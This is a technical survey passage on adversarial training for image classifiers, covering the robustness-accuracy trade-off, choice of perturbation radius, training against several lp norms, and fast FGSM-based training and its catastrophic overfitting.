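Tsipras and colleagues gave the best-known argument that robustness must sometimes reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). They constructed a classification problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

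Suppose p is 95%, η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the weak features.

An l∞ attacker with a radius of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Their average then has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot reverse the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

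No cleverer classifier can escape the conflict. For any classifier on this problem,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-\text{clean accuracy})\qquad\text{if }\varepsilon\ge 2\eta$$

When p is 95%, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this as the reason robust training can look statistically inefficient, since it has to ignore features that carry real information.

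The conflict depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.01, the attacker only lowers the mean of the weak features' average to 0.02y. The sign of that average is still correct 97.7% of the time, making it more accurate than the strong feature. The weak features would therefore still be worth using under a small budget.

The argument proves that such problems exist, but not that classifying photographs is one of them. In 2020, Yang and colleagues argued that common image datasets are different because their classes are well separated. If every pair of images with different labels is more than 2ε apart, no perturbed image can be within ε of both, so some classifier gets every image right under every allowed perturbation. They measured the l∞ distances between differently labeled images in CIFAR-10 and other datasets and found that these were well above twice the usual radii. In the model of Tsipras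 and colleagues, the classes overlap and no such classifier exists.

This reply shows that the trade-off is not a property of the images in these datasets. A network may still be unable to learn the robust classifier from 50,000 examples, and the separation between known images places few limits on how a classifier behaves on new ones.

According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), Preetum Nakkiran gave another explanation for the loss of accuracy, which is that the classifiers are too simple. A robust decision boundary may need to be more complicated than an ordinary one. Mądry and colleagues had seen an extreme case in which some small networks learned to give every image the same label when trained against PGD, although ordinary training made them accurate.

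Experiments with more data give the clearest evidence that much of the loss is avoidable. Gowal and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 images labeled by a separate classifier. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.9%, and robust accuracy from 50.8% to 58.4%. RobustBench lists a network of the same design, trained with 20 million generated images, at 92.4% clean and 67.3% robust accuracy. The two accuracies could not both have kept rising if the original network had been at a fundamental limit.

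But a trade-off remains at any given amount of data. With the 500,000 extra images, TRADES scored one point higher than the usual method on robust accuracy and 2.6 points lower on clean accuracy. Even the network trained on 20 million generated images has a clean accuracy below the roughly 95% that ordinary training reaches with similar networks.

Recent papers still treat the trade-off as unsolved. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) calls it hard to handle and links it to the features that models learn. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the trade-off by splitting the task between two copies of the network, one trained on unaltered images and the other on adversarial examples. A third set of weights follows a running average of the two, and both copies periodically restart from that average. They report a better balance than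 earlier methods achieved, but such gains tend to be small. RPAT++, proposed in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, improved on ReBAT by 0.5 points in clean accuracy and 0.3 points under AutoAttack, far less than extra data brings.

### When a perturbation changes the picture

Adversarial training keeps the original label, which is only right if the perturbed image still shows the same thing, so any sensible radius has an upper limit. The limit is clearest under l∞, where a radius of 0.5 lets the attacker erase the picture. Mądry and colleagues used this to criticise an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7 after testing its network only with FGSM.

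The label can become wrong well before that point. An l2 radius of 4.5 on MNIST is enough to turn 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white, which could add a short stroke to a digit. Mądry and colleagues found that attacks of this size could confuse people. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and his co-authors used an l2 radius of 4.7 and an l∞ radius of about 32/255 to produce clearly visible changes in CIFAR-10 images. They considered training at those sizes impossible because the attack could change an image's true class.

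The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between images in a dataset do not rule this out, because an attacker can create a new image that looks like another class even if no real image of that class is nearby. Some labels are doubtful even at the usual radius of 8/255, where scaling studies suggest a ceiling of roughly 90% robust accuracy.

A network trained with too large a radius can learn to ignore changes that matter, a problem called excessive invariance. Suppose someone alters a handwritten 3, within the budget, until people read it as a 5. A network that still answers "3" counts as robust, although it is now wrong. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues made such images for MNIST and showed them to people and to robust networks. The networks, including some with a proof that their answer would not change, often kept the original label when people saw a different digit. Training networks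 to be more robust made this error more common. If the radius is too large, a classifier can therefore have higher robust accuracy than another and still be worse.

### A different radius for each image

With a single radius, a clear photograph of a truck gets the same perturbation budget as a blurred one that could almost be a car. In 2019, Balaji and colleagues proposed giving each training image its own radius. Their method raises the radius if the network still classifies the image correctly under attack and lowers it if the network fails. Images near the boundary between classes get small perturbations, which protects accuracy on clean images.

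Other methods weaken the attack instead of storing a radius for each image. Wang and colleagues describe methods that use fewer attack steps or smaller budgets, on the view that overly strong adversarial examples reduce clean accuracy. Kang and colleagues more simply drew each training radius at random between zero and the maximum, which improved accuracy under smaller attacks.

When the radius varies between images, the training loss no longer corresponds to one stated budget. The images with the smallest radii are also the ones an attacker can most easily push over the decision boundary, and a test at a fixed radius still counts those failures. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues thought adaptive radii might be important for understanding why robustness fails to carry over to new images, but they called the subject largely under-explored.

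### Choosing a radius

Most researchers take the radius from earlier papers to keep their results comparable. An engineer who wants to protect a real system has to start by asking which changes an attacker can make and which of those leave the correct answer unchanged. People should then look at adversarial examples made at the proposed radius against an adversarially trained network, since attacks on ordinary networks often succeed without visibly changing the picture. If the examples confuse people, the radius is too large.

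How much clean accuracy to give up depends on how often attacks occur. Among MadryLab's four l2 networks, if every error counts equally and attackers use a radius of 0.5, the ordinary network makes the fewest errors overall when attackers alter less than about 4% of the inputs. Between 4% and 20%, the network trained at 0.25 is best, and above 20%, the network trained at 0.5 is best. The network trained at 1.0 is never the best choice against these attacks. If attackers use a radius of 1.0 instead, the ordinary network is best up to about 10%, the network trained at 0.5 is best from there to about 43%, and the network trained at 1.0 is best above that.

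These percentages suit a system in which attacks are rare and each error does limited harm. In a malware filter, an attacker needs only one file to get through and can keep trying, so accuracy under attack matters far more than the attacks' share of the traffic implies. A photo-sorting program has few attackers, and its users would notice the loss of accuracy on clean images every day.

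## Robustness to one norm and to several

A network trained under one norm can have almost no robustness under another. An attacker who can choose among norms will pick the one under which the network is least robust. Researchers therefore also report union accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after attacks under every norm considered. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest robust accuracy measured under any single one of these norms.

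### How robustness transfers

Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each trained under a single norm at the usual radius. The l1 network is the one from their earlier work on l1-APGD. All figures are percentages:

| Training norm | Clean | l∞, 8/255 | l2, 0.5 | l1, 12 | Union |
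|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| l2 | 88.2 | 29.8 | 68.6 | 27.5 | 23.1 |
| l1 | 87.1 | 22.0 | 64.8 | 60.3 | 22.0 |

The budgets differ in difficulty, so the fair comparison is between networks within each column. All three networks resist l2 attacks fairly well, and the l1-trained one comes within four points of the l2-trained one. Robustness does not transfer between l∞ and l1. Under l1 attacks, the l∞-trained network is more than 50 points worse than the l1-trained one.

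The linear case suggests why. Training against l∞ attacks makes a linear model rely on a few pixel values, and an l1 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation budget on those. Training against l1 attacks spreads that reliance over many values, which an l∞ attacker can change all at once.

In 2026, Yan and colleagues trained the same type of network and found similar union accuracies, 8.1% after l∞ training and 17.1% after l1 training. On ImageNet, an l∞-trained ResNet-50 had 29.8% accuracy under l∞ attacks of radius 4/255 and 0% under l1 attacks of radius 255.

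### A case where the two norms exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh proved that the conflict between l∞ and l1 can be total. They used the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, with its one strong feature, which matches the label y with probability p, and its many weak features, which have mean ηy. The l∞ attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, and the l1 attacker may make changes that add up to 2. Every classifier then satisfies

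$$\tfrac12\left(\text{error under }l_\infty+\text{error under }l_1\right)\ge\tfrac12$$

Both labels are equally likely, so a classifier that always outputs +1 has an error of one half under both attacks. No classifier has a lower error on average.

The numbers from the earlier example show how the two kinds of feature compete. With p = 95%, η = 0.03 and 10,000 weak features, the accuracies are:

| Classifier uses | No attack | l∞, 0.06 | l1, 2 | Average under attack |
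|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| The sum of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 50% |

As before, the l∞ attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. The l1 attacker can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, which requires a budget of exactly 2. The same budget would lower the sum of the weak features only from about 300 to 298.

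Even if a classifier combines both kinds of feature, its accuracies under the l1 and l∞ attacks add up to at most 100%. Suppose the l1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an input labelled +1, while the l∞ attacker raises every weak feature of an input labelled −1 by 2η. In both altered inputs, the strong feature is −1 with probability p and the weak features have mean +η. The two inputs follow the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same argument holds with the labels exchanged, which gives the bound.

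This argument holds only if the budgets are large enough to reverse the strong feature and all the weak ones. With smaller budgets the two distributions differ, and a classifier may be able to tell them apart. Tramèr and Boneh also call the model much simpler than real data, and suggest only that networks learn superficial patterns with some of the same properties. On CIFAR-10, the conflict at the usual radii is not total, because networks trained against several norms reach union accuracies above 40%, whereas random guessing among ten classes would give 10%.

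Tramèr and Boneh found a milder trade-off in their own CIFAR-10 experiment, which used an l∞ radius of 4/255 and an l1 radius of 7.8, both smaller than usual. Separately trained networks reached 71.0% accuracy under l∞ attacks and 66.2% under l1 attacks. A single network that matched both figures could have a union accuracy of at most 66.2%, which it would reach if every image it misclassified under l∞ attacks was also misclassified under l1 attacks. The best network trained against both norms reached a union accuracy of 61.1%.

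The same training achieved the 66.2% against l1 alone, so better methods could exceed it. The jointly trained networks had 100% accuracy on the training images, so the shortfall arose on new images, and more training data might reduce it.

### Schemes for training against several norms

To train against several norms, the min-max objective takes the worst case over the norms as well:

$$\min_\theta\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

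Tramèr and Boneh's maximum scheme follows this formula directly. It runs a complete attack under each norm and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss. Their average scheme runs the same attacks but trains on all the resulting perturbations instead of discarding all but one. However, it lowers the average loss over the norms, and an attacker who can choose the norm will choose the one with the highest loss.

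Maini and colleagues combined the norms inside a single attack, which they called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD computes one gradient, tries the steepest step for each norm with that norm's own projection, and keeps whichever result has the highest loss:

$$\delta^{(p)}=\Pi_p\big(\delta_t+v_p(\delta_t)\big),\qquad \delta_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\delta^{(p)}}L(\theta,x+\delta^{(p)},y)$$

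The search can switch norms between steps, which separate attacks cannot do. Each step takes three forward passes but only one backward pass.

Maini and colleagues also found MSD much easier to tune. On MNIST, where gradient masking often interferes with training against several norms, about 40% of the MSD settings they tried gave a union accuracy above 50%. Only 10% of the settings for the maximum scheme gave a union accuracy above 40%.

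Other schemes attack each batch under one norm, which takes about as much compute as ordinary adversarial training. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), from Madaan and colleagues, picks one of the three norms at random. Croce and Hein's extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) leaves out l2 and switches between l1 and l∞. It picks l1 with probability e₁/(e₁ + e∞), where e₁ and e∞ are the network's recent error rates under the l1 and l∞ training attacks, so it trains more often with the norm that has the higher error rate.

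Croce and Hein compared the schemes by training a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 84.0% | 6.3% | 151 |
| Average | 84.6% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Maximum | 80.4% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 43.9% | 306 |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.4% | 161 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 42.4% | 160 |

Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD and 34.9% for the maximum scheme. Croce and Hein attacked the original MSD network with APGD and reduced its union accuracy to 41.4%. When they trained their own networks with both schemes, MSD was no more accurate than the maximum scheme but took a third less time to train.

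E-AT took about a third as long as the maximum scheme, and its union accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The comparison is slightly uneven because SAT and E-AT trained with APGD, while the other three multi-norm schemes used older attacks. Stronger attacks might therefore have improved the maximum scheme further.

### Why l1 and l∞ may be enough

E-AT never trains on l2 perturbations, yet its network had 66.4% accuracy under l2 attacks, compared with 66.0% for the maximum scheme and 68.7% for a network trained only against l2. For a linear classifier with weights w and margin m, the dual norms explain this. Robustness under l1 requires m > ε₁ max|wᵢ|, and robustness under l∞ requires m > ε∞ Σ|wᵢ|. Multiplying the two conditions gives

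$$m^2>\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty\,\max_i|w_i|\sum_i|w_i|\ \ge\ \varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_2^2$$

The last step holds because each wᵢ² is at most |wᵢ| times the largest absolute weight. Taking square roots gives m > √(ε₁ε∞) ‖w‖₂, which is the condition for robustness at an l2 radius of √(ε₁ε∞). With the usual values ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, the l2 radius is about 0.61, more than the usual 0.5.

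The same argument can be made geometrically. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so if no perturbation in the l1 or l∞ budget crosses it, no weighted average of such perturbations does either. These averages form the convex hull of the two budgets. The largest l2 ball inside the hull has a radius of about 0.6, compared with 0.22 for the largest l2 ball inside the union of the budgets. If the boundary is strongly curved, robustness under l1 and l∞ guarantees only the smaller radius.

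Several experiments suggest that the larger radius is roughly right for neural networks, even though their boundaries are curved. Croce and Hein trained networks with different pairs of radii, from ε∞ = 16/255 and ε₁ = 6 to ε∞ = 4/255 and ε₁ = 24, keeping the product ε₁ε∞ constant. The networks were about equally robust under l2, although the l2 radius that the two budgets alone would guarantee ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. During training with the maximum scheme, the l2 attack almost never produced the highest loss.

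Tramèr and Boneh had tested the hull more directly with a mixed attack, which uses part of the l∞ budget and the remaining fraction of the l1 budget on the same image and can therefore reach any perturbation in the hull. The attack lowered the accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 network only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

The argument also implies that E-AT should fail when the l2 test radius is too large. On MNIST, with radii of 0.3 for l∞ and 10 for l1, it implies robustness up to an l2 radius of about 1.7, but the usual test radius is 2. At that radius, E-AT had 56.4% accuracy, and SAT, which also trains on l2 perturbations, had 65.7%.

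### Fine-tuning from one norm to others

A network that is already robust under one norm needs little further training to become robust under the others. Croce and Hein trained the l∞-trained ResNet-18 with E-AT for three more epochs, which raised its union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%. Three epochs of the maximum scheme gave the same union accuracy but took 466 seconds per epoch instead of 160. With E-AT, accuracy under l1 rose from 7.7% to 48.7%, and accuracy under l∞ fell from 48.1% to 44.3%. SAT reached a union accuracy of 41.0% in the same time as E-AT, so leaving out l2 added only about a percentage point.

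The starting network matters more than the choice between these schemes. Three epochs of E-AT on an ordinary network gave a union accuracy of 29.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 66.6%. Starting from the l1-trained or l2-trained network gave a union accuracy of about 40%. The l∞-trained network was the best starting point because l∞ is the hardest of the three budgets for these networks, so it largely determines union accuracy.

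Fine-tuning saves the most time on large networks. One epoch of adversarial training took about 6,100 seconds for a WideResNet-70-16, the largest CIFAR-10 network in the study, even without extra data. Three epochs of E-AT raised that network's union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%. On ImageNet, one epoch raised the union accuracy of a vision transformer from 2.7% to 26.7%.

Croce and Hein also took networks trained against one norm and fine-tuned them against another. Three epochs of l1 training raised the same WideResNet's l1 accuracy from 8.1% to 70.2%, but its l∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 33.9%. Three epochs of l2 training gave 80.0% accuracy under l2, close to the 81.7% of a network trained against l2 from the start. The l∞-trained network had evidently learned much that is useful under other norms, but further training against only one of them quickly erodes its l∞ robustness.

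### RAMP and later methods

Jiang and Singh, in *RAMP* (2024), try to prevent this erosion. They first identify the two norms that are hardest to defend against, which at the usual CIFAR-10 radii are l∞ and l1. For each image, RAMP then makes one adversarial example under each of these norms and minimises

$$L_{\max}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\infty\,\|\,q_1\big)$$

Here L_max is the higher of the two losses, as in the maximum scheme. q∞ and q₁ are the network's output probabilities on the two examples, and the KL divergence measures how far q₁ is from q∞. RAMP computes it only for images that the network still classifies correctly under the l∞ attack, and so pushes the network to give the same correct answer under l1.

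When training from scratch, RAMP also combines adversarial training with ordinary training. It runs one epoch of each from the same starting weights and compares the two weight changes layer by layer. Where the changes point in broadly similar directions, it mixes part of the ordinary change into the adversarial one. With l∞ training alone, this step raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%.

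A 2026 method, *S2O*, adds a penalty intended to reduce correlations between a network's weights and can be combined with RAMP. The table gives union accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, in percent. The l1 radius is 12 throughout, and only figures within a column are comparable:

| Training | l∞ 8/255, l2 0.5 | l∞ 2/255, l2 0.5 | l∞ 8/255, l2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 42.4 | 55.4 | 25.5 |
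| Maximum | 44.0 | 56.4 | 35.6 |
| RAMP | 44.6 | 59.1 | 37.1 |
| RAMP with *S2O* | – | 59.9 | 37.5 |

At the usual radii, in the first column, RAMP's lead over the maximum scheme is no larger than the variation between training runs. Jiang and Singh took the E-AT and maximum figures in that column from Croce and Hein. In the last column, E-AT does badly because the l2 radius of 1.5 is far beyond the 0.61 guaranteed by the convex-hull argument. RAMP avoids this problem by training on l2 and l∞ in that setting. The further gains from *S2O* are below one point.

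RAMP's advantage is clearer in fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, where the WideResNet-70-16 reached a union accuracy of 53.3% with RAMP and 51.6% with E-AT. Its lead on ImageNet is less certain. Jiang and Singh report 20.9% for RAMP and 17.8% for E-AT with a ResNet-50, but Croce and Hein had reported 21.7% for E-AT from the same starting network at the same radii. Differences in training or testing can therefore be as large as the gain from a new method.

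Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, question whether a single set of weights should handle every norm. They train one network against l1 and another against l∞, then find a curved path between the two sets of weights along which the intermediate networks also resist attacks. From this path they take four specialists, one for clean images and one for each norm. The final network has a separate version of three layers for each specialist and shares the rest. A small router picks which version to use for each image.

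An attacker could try to steer an image to the wrong specialist. Zhang and Wang therefore choose specialists only from points on the path whose worst-norm accuracy is within two percentage points of the best found. On CIFAR-100, at the usual radii, their method improved union accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over the better of MSD and one other earlier method. They did not compare it with E-AT or RAMP. The method requires two complete adversarial training runs before work on the path can begin.

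### Changes outside every norm ball

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values by large amounts, so the rotated image usually lies far outside all three budgets. Tramèr and Boneh attacked CIFAR-10 networks by searching for the worst combination of rotation, up to 30 degrees, and shift, up to three pixels. An ordinary network classified 5.9% of the attacked images correctly and an l∞-trained one about 9%, so l∞ training gave almost no protection.

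Training against both kinds of attack gave a union accuracy of 65.7%. Combining a smaller rotation and shift with a smaller l∞ perturbation reduced this to 56.0%, a drop of 9.7 points, compared with three points from mixing l1 and l∞. The convex-hull argument does not extend to rotations, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that such a combination can be stronger than either attack alone, even against a linear classifier.

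Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10 networks against eight attacks that none of the norm-based schemes had used in training. Three of these change a few pixels, a small patch or the frame of the image. The others add fog, snow or striped noise, warp the image, or alter its JPEG encoding. They also measured accuracy on common corruptions, which are random effects such as noise and blur that nobody has optimised to cause errors. All figures are percentages:

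| Training | Clean | Common corruptions | Fog attack | Mean of eight attacks | All eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 71.6 | 47.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| l∞ | 81.9 | 72.6 | 36.0 | 30.5 | 2.0 |
| l2 | 87.8 | 79.2 | 44.9 | 29.6 | 4.5 |
| l1 | 83.5 | 75.0 | 35.6 | 34.9 | 8.6 |
| Maximum | 80.1 | 71.3 | 34.5 | 39.7 | 15.3 |
| E-AT | 79.1 | 71.3 | 34.8 | 40.4 | 15.9 |

Training against several norms nearly doubled the share of images classified correctly under all eight attacks, compared with training against the best single norm. But even E-AT's network misclassified 84% of the images under at least one attack. Against the fog attack, every adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one.

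For common corruptions, l2 training helped most, and E-AT was no better than ordinary training. Jiang and Singh found a similar pattern with RAMP, which had 75.5% accuracy on them, compared with 71.5% for E-AT, 77.2% for l2 training and 78.2% for l1 training. They also tested a network that Diffenderfer and colleagues had designed for such corruptions. It classified 91.1% of the corrupted images correctly, but when tested with six attacks similar to Croce and Hein's, it misclassified every image under at least one of them.

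## Training with FGSM instead of PGD

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack, so the fastest version replaces PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of full size. Each update then takes two gradient computations, one for the attack and one for the weights, compared with eight for seven-step PGD. FGSM training works nearly as well as PGD training at small radii, but at larger radii the network can lose all its robustness within a single epoch. Much of the research on FGSM training has been about preventing this.

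### Why one step can be enough, and why it can fail

Suppose the loss is linear throughout an l∞ budget of radius ε, so that its gradient g is the same at every allowed perturbation. As with the linear classifier, the FGSM perturbation, δ = ε sign(g), then reaches the true maximum:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)=L(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$$

Further steps could not improve on it.

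FGSM can fail if the loss curves inside the budget. For example, if every pixel value moves by s/255 in the direction FGSM chooses, the loss might be 0.5 + 0.4s − 0.05s². It starts at 0.5, peaks at 1.3 when s = 4, and returns to 0.5 when s = 8. With a radius of 8/255, FGSM jumps to s = 8 and leaves the loss unchanged, while PGD with steps of 2/255 stops at the peak. With a radius of 2/255, FGSM does as well as PGD on this line because the loss is still rising at the edge of the budget.

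Training with FGSM can make the problem worse. The weight updates can lower the training loss by curving the loss surface so that it dips exactly where FGSM lands, while adversarial examples remain nearby.

### Early results and label leaking

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM training in 2014. They minimised the average of the losses on the original image and its FGSM version. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.25, this lowered the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they tested the network only with FGSM examples, so the result did not show whether it could resist a stronger attack.

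In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tried FGSM training on ImageNet and found that some networks classified FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and its single step changes the image so consistently that a network can learn to predict the label from the perturbation. The three researchers recommended one-step attacks that do not use the correct label.

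Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at a radius of 8/255. It had 90.3% accuracy on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. At smaller radii, they found FGSM reasonable for training, because the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD found similar perturbations.

### How catastrophic overfitting unfolds

Wong, Rice and Kolter gave the collapse its present name, catastrophic overfitting, in 2020. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. At first, training went well. The average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so one step was finding nearly the worst perturbation. Around epoch 23, this changed abruptly:

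| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the input gradient at an image and the input gradient at a random point within the image's perturbation budget. It equals 1 for a linear loss. When it is 0.05, the two gradients are almost perpendicular, so the gradient at the image is a poor predictor of the gradient elsewhere in the budget.

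Teymourian and colleagues tracked a CIFAR-10 run batch by batch and found that alignment began to fall at about batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. They proposed a similar measure, PertAlign, which compares the gradient from the attack with the gradient at the perturbed image. The weight update already computes nearly all of the second gradient, so PertAlign adds almost no computation.

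They also tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, which they call epsilon overfitting. The network has learned to have a low loss at about the distance the training attack reaches, but the loss is high between the original input and that point, as in the quadratic example.

Clean accuracy usually stays high during the collapse, so it is not a useful warning sign. A sudden rise in FGSM accuracy is a better one, especially if it exceeds clean accuracy. The most direct check is to run PGD regularly on held-out images. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, did this every 20 batches. If PGD accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, they switched to ten-step PGD training for the next 20 batches, which usually restored robustness. Robust overfitting,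 by contrast, is a gradual decline in robustness late in training.

### What a random start does

Wong, Rice and Kolter's remedy was to start FGSM from a random point η in the budget:

$$\delta=\Pi\big(\eta+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y))\big),\qquad \alpha=1.25\,\varepsilon$$

Here Π is the l∞ projection. FGSM training with this random start, a short schedule and lower-precision arithmetic reached about 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in six minutes. Tramèr and colleagues had tried a smaller random start two years earlier.

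Wong and his co-authors suggested the random start helps by varying the perturbations. Ordinary FGSM always moves to a corner of the budget, where every pixel value changes by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by moving the result of ten-step PGD to the nearest corner during training. This gave a robust accuracy of 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training and 0% for FGSM training. Training only on corners is therefore harmless if the corners are well chosen.

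They argued that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter. Suppose the radius is 8/255 and the step is +10/255. A pixel value that starts at +5/255 stops at the limit of 8/255, and one that starts at −6/255 ends at only 4/255. For an image with d pixel values, the average length of the perturbation is at most

$$\sqrt d\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

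With α = 1.25ε, this length equals that of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by about 7/255. They therefore trained using FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start. They stopped each run early to avoid the collapse and got 45.4% robust accuracy with the shorter step, 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with the full step.

The random start raised the largest usable radius on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was again 0% at 10/255. Even with early stopping, FGSM training with a random start reached only 22.2% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD.

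Li and colleagues found that FGSM training with random starts can also collapse at 8/255, but often recovers within a few batches. Testing once per epoch had missed these brief collapses. Recovery became less reliable in long runs, and all 25 of their 100-epoch runs, each with a different random seed, collapsed before epoch 70. FGSM training without random starts stayed robust over a long schedule as long as they used short periods of PGD training to recover from collapses. This supports their view that successful FGSM training depends more on recovering from collapses than on avoiding every one.

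### GradAlign and N-FGSM

Andriushchenko and Flammarion designed GradAlign to keep the loss close to linear. It adds a penalty to the training loss, where η is again a random point in the budget:

$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients. With it, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse even at a radius of 32/255. Lowering the penalty requires differentiating through the input gradients, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM and used up most of the time saved by taking only one step.

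Other researchers have not always found GradAlign stable. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, ran it three times on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and it collapsed every time. The two groups used different training settings, so GradAlign may need retuning when the settings change.

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues published in 2022, needs no penalty. The usual CIFAR-10 recipe is:

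1. Add random noise between −2ε and 2ε to each pixel value.
2. Compute the input gradient at the noisy image.
3. Add ε times the sign of that gradient to the noisy image.
4. Keep pixel values between 0 and 1, but do not project the perturbation back into the budget.
5. Update the weights on the result.

A single pixel value can change by as much as 3ε. If the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, the root-mean-square change is √(4/3 + 1) ε, or about 1.5ε. N-FGSM perturbations are therefore typically longer than those of plain FGSM, yet N-FGSM is far more stable. So shortening the perturbation is not the only way to prevent the collapse. One plausible reason for N-FGSM's stability is that training on very noisy images discourages sharp dips in the loss.

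### What causes the collapse?

The clearest evidence for a cause comes from a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained at 10/255. It collapsed just as deep networks do. One filter had become an edge detector of a type that strongly amplifies noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the other filters' weights. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 back to its pre-collapse value of 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

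Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, link the collapse to the concentration of the gradient. They measure this concentration with the participation ratio, which is the effective support from the l1 experiments computed on the gradient instead of the perturbation. The ratio fell sharply when the collapse began. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, however small its gradient entry. If the gradient is concentrated in 1% of the pixel values, the other 99% still receive full-size changes, and the cosine of the angle between the FGSM step and the gradient is 0.1. Tiny errors in the small entries can then reverse large parts of the perturbation.

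Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network during training and later activates with a trigger pattern. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain weak patterns that identify the correct class, and that the network learns a separate pathway that uses these patterns instead of the image. Their account explains why accuracy under FGSM can exceed clean accuracy, and it revives the older idea of label leaking.

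One test of this account added a penalty that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class. For a ResNet-18 trained with random-start FGSM at 16/255, this raised the final accuracy under AutoAttack from 0% to 14.8%. Collapsed networks also had some unusually large weights, and a penalty on these weights raised accuracy to 15.7%. One epoch of ordinary training on unaltered images reversed the collapse in some networks, although the collapse tended to return.

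The remedies' success does not prove the backdoor account, because a penalty that varies the perturbations or restrains large weights could help for other reasons. A measurement by Zhao and his co-authors also fits the account poorly. The FGSM perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct in stable networks but overlapped almost completely in collapsed ones. If the perturbations were reliable class labels, one would expect the opposite. The group replies that the class patterns are only a small part of each perturbation.

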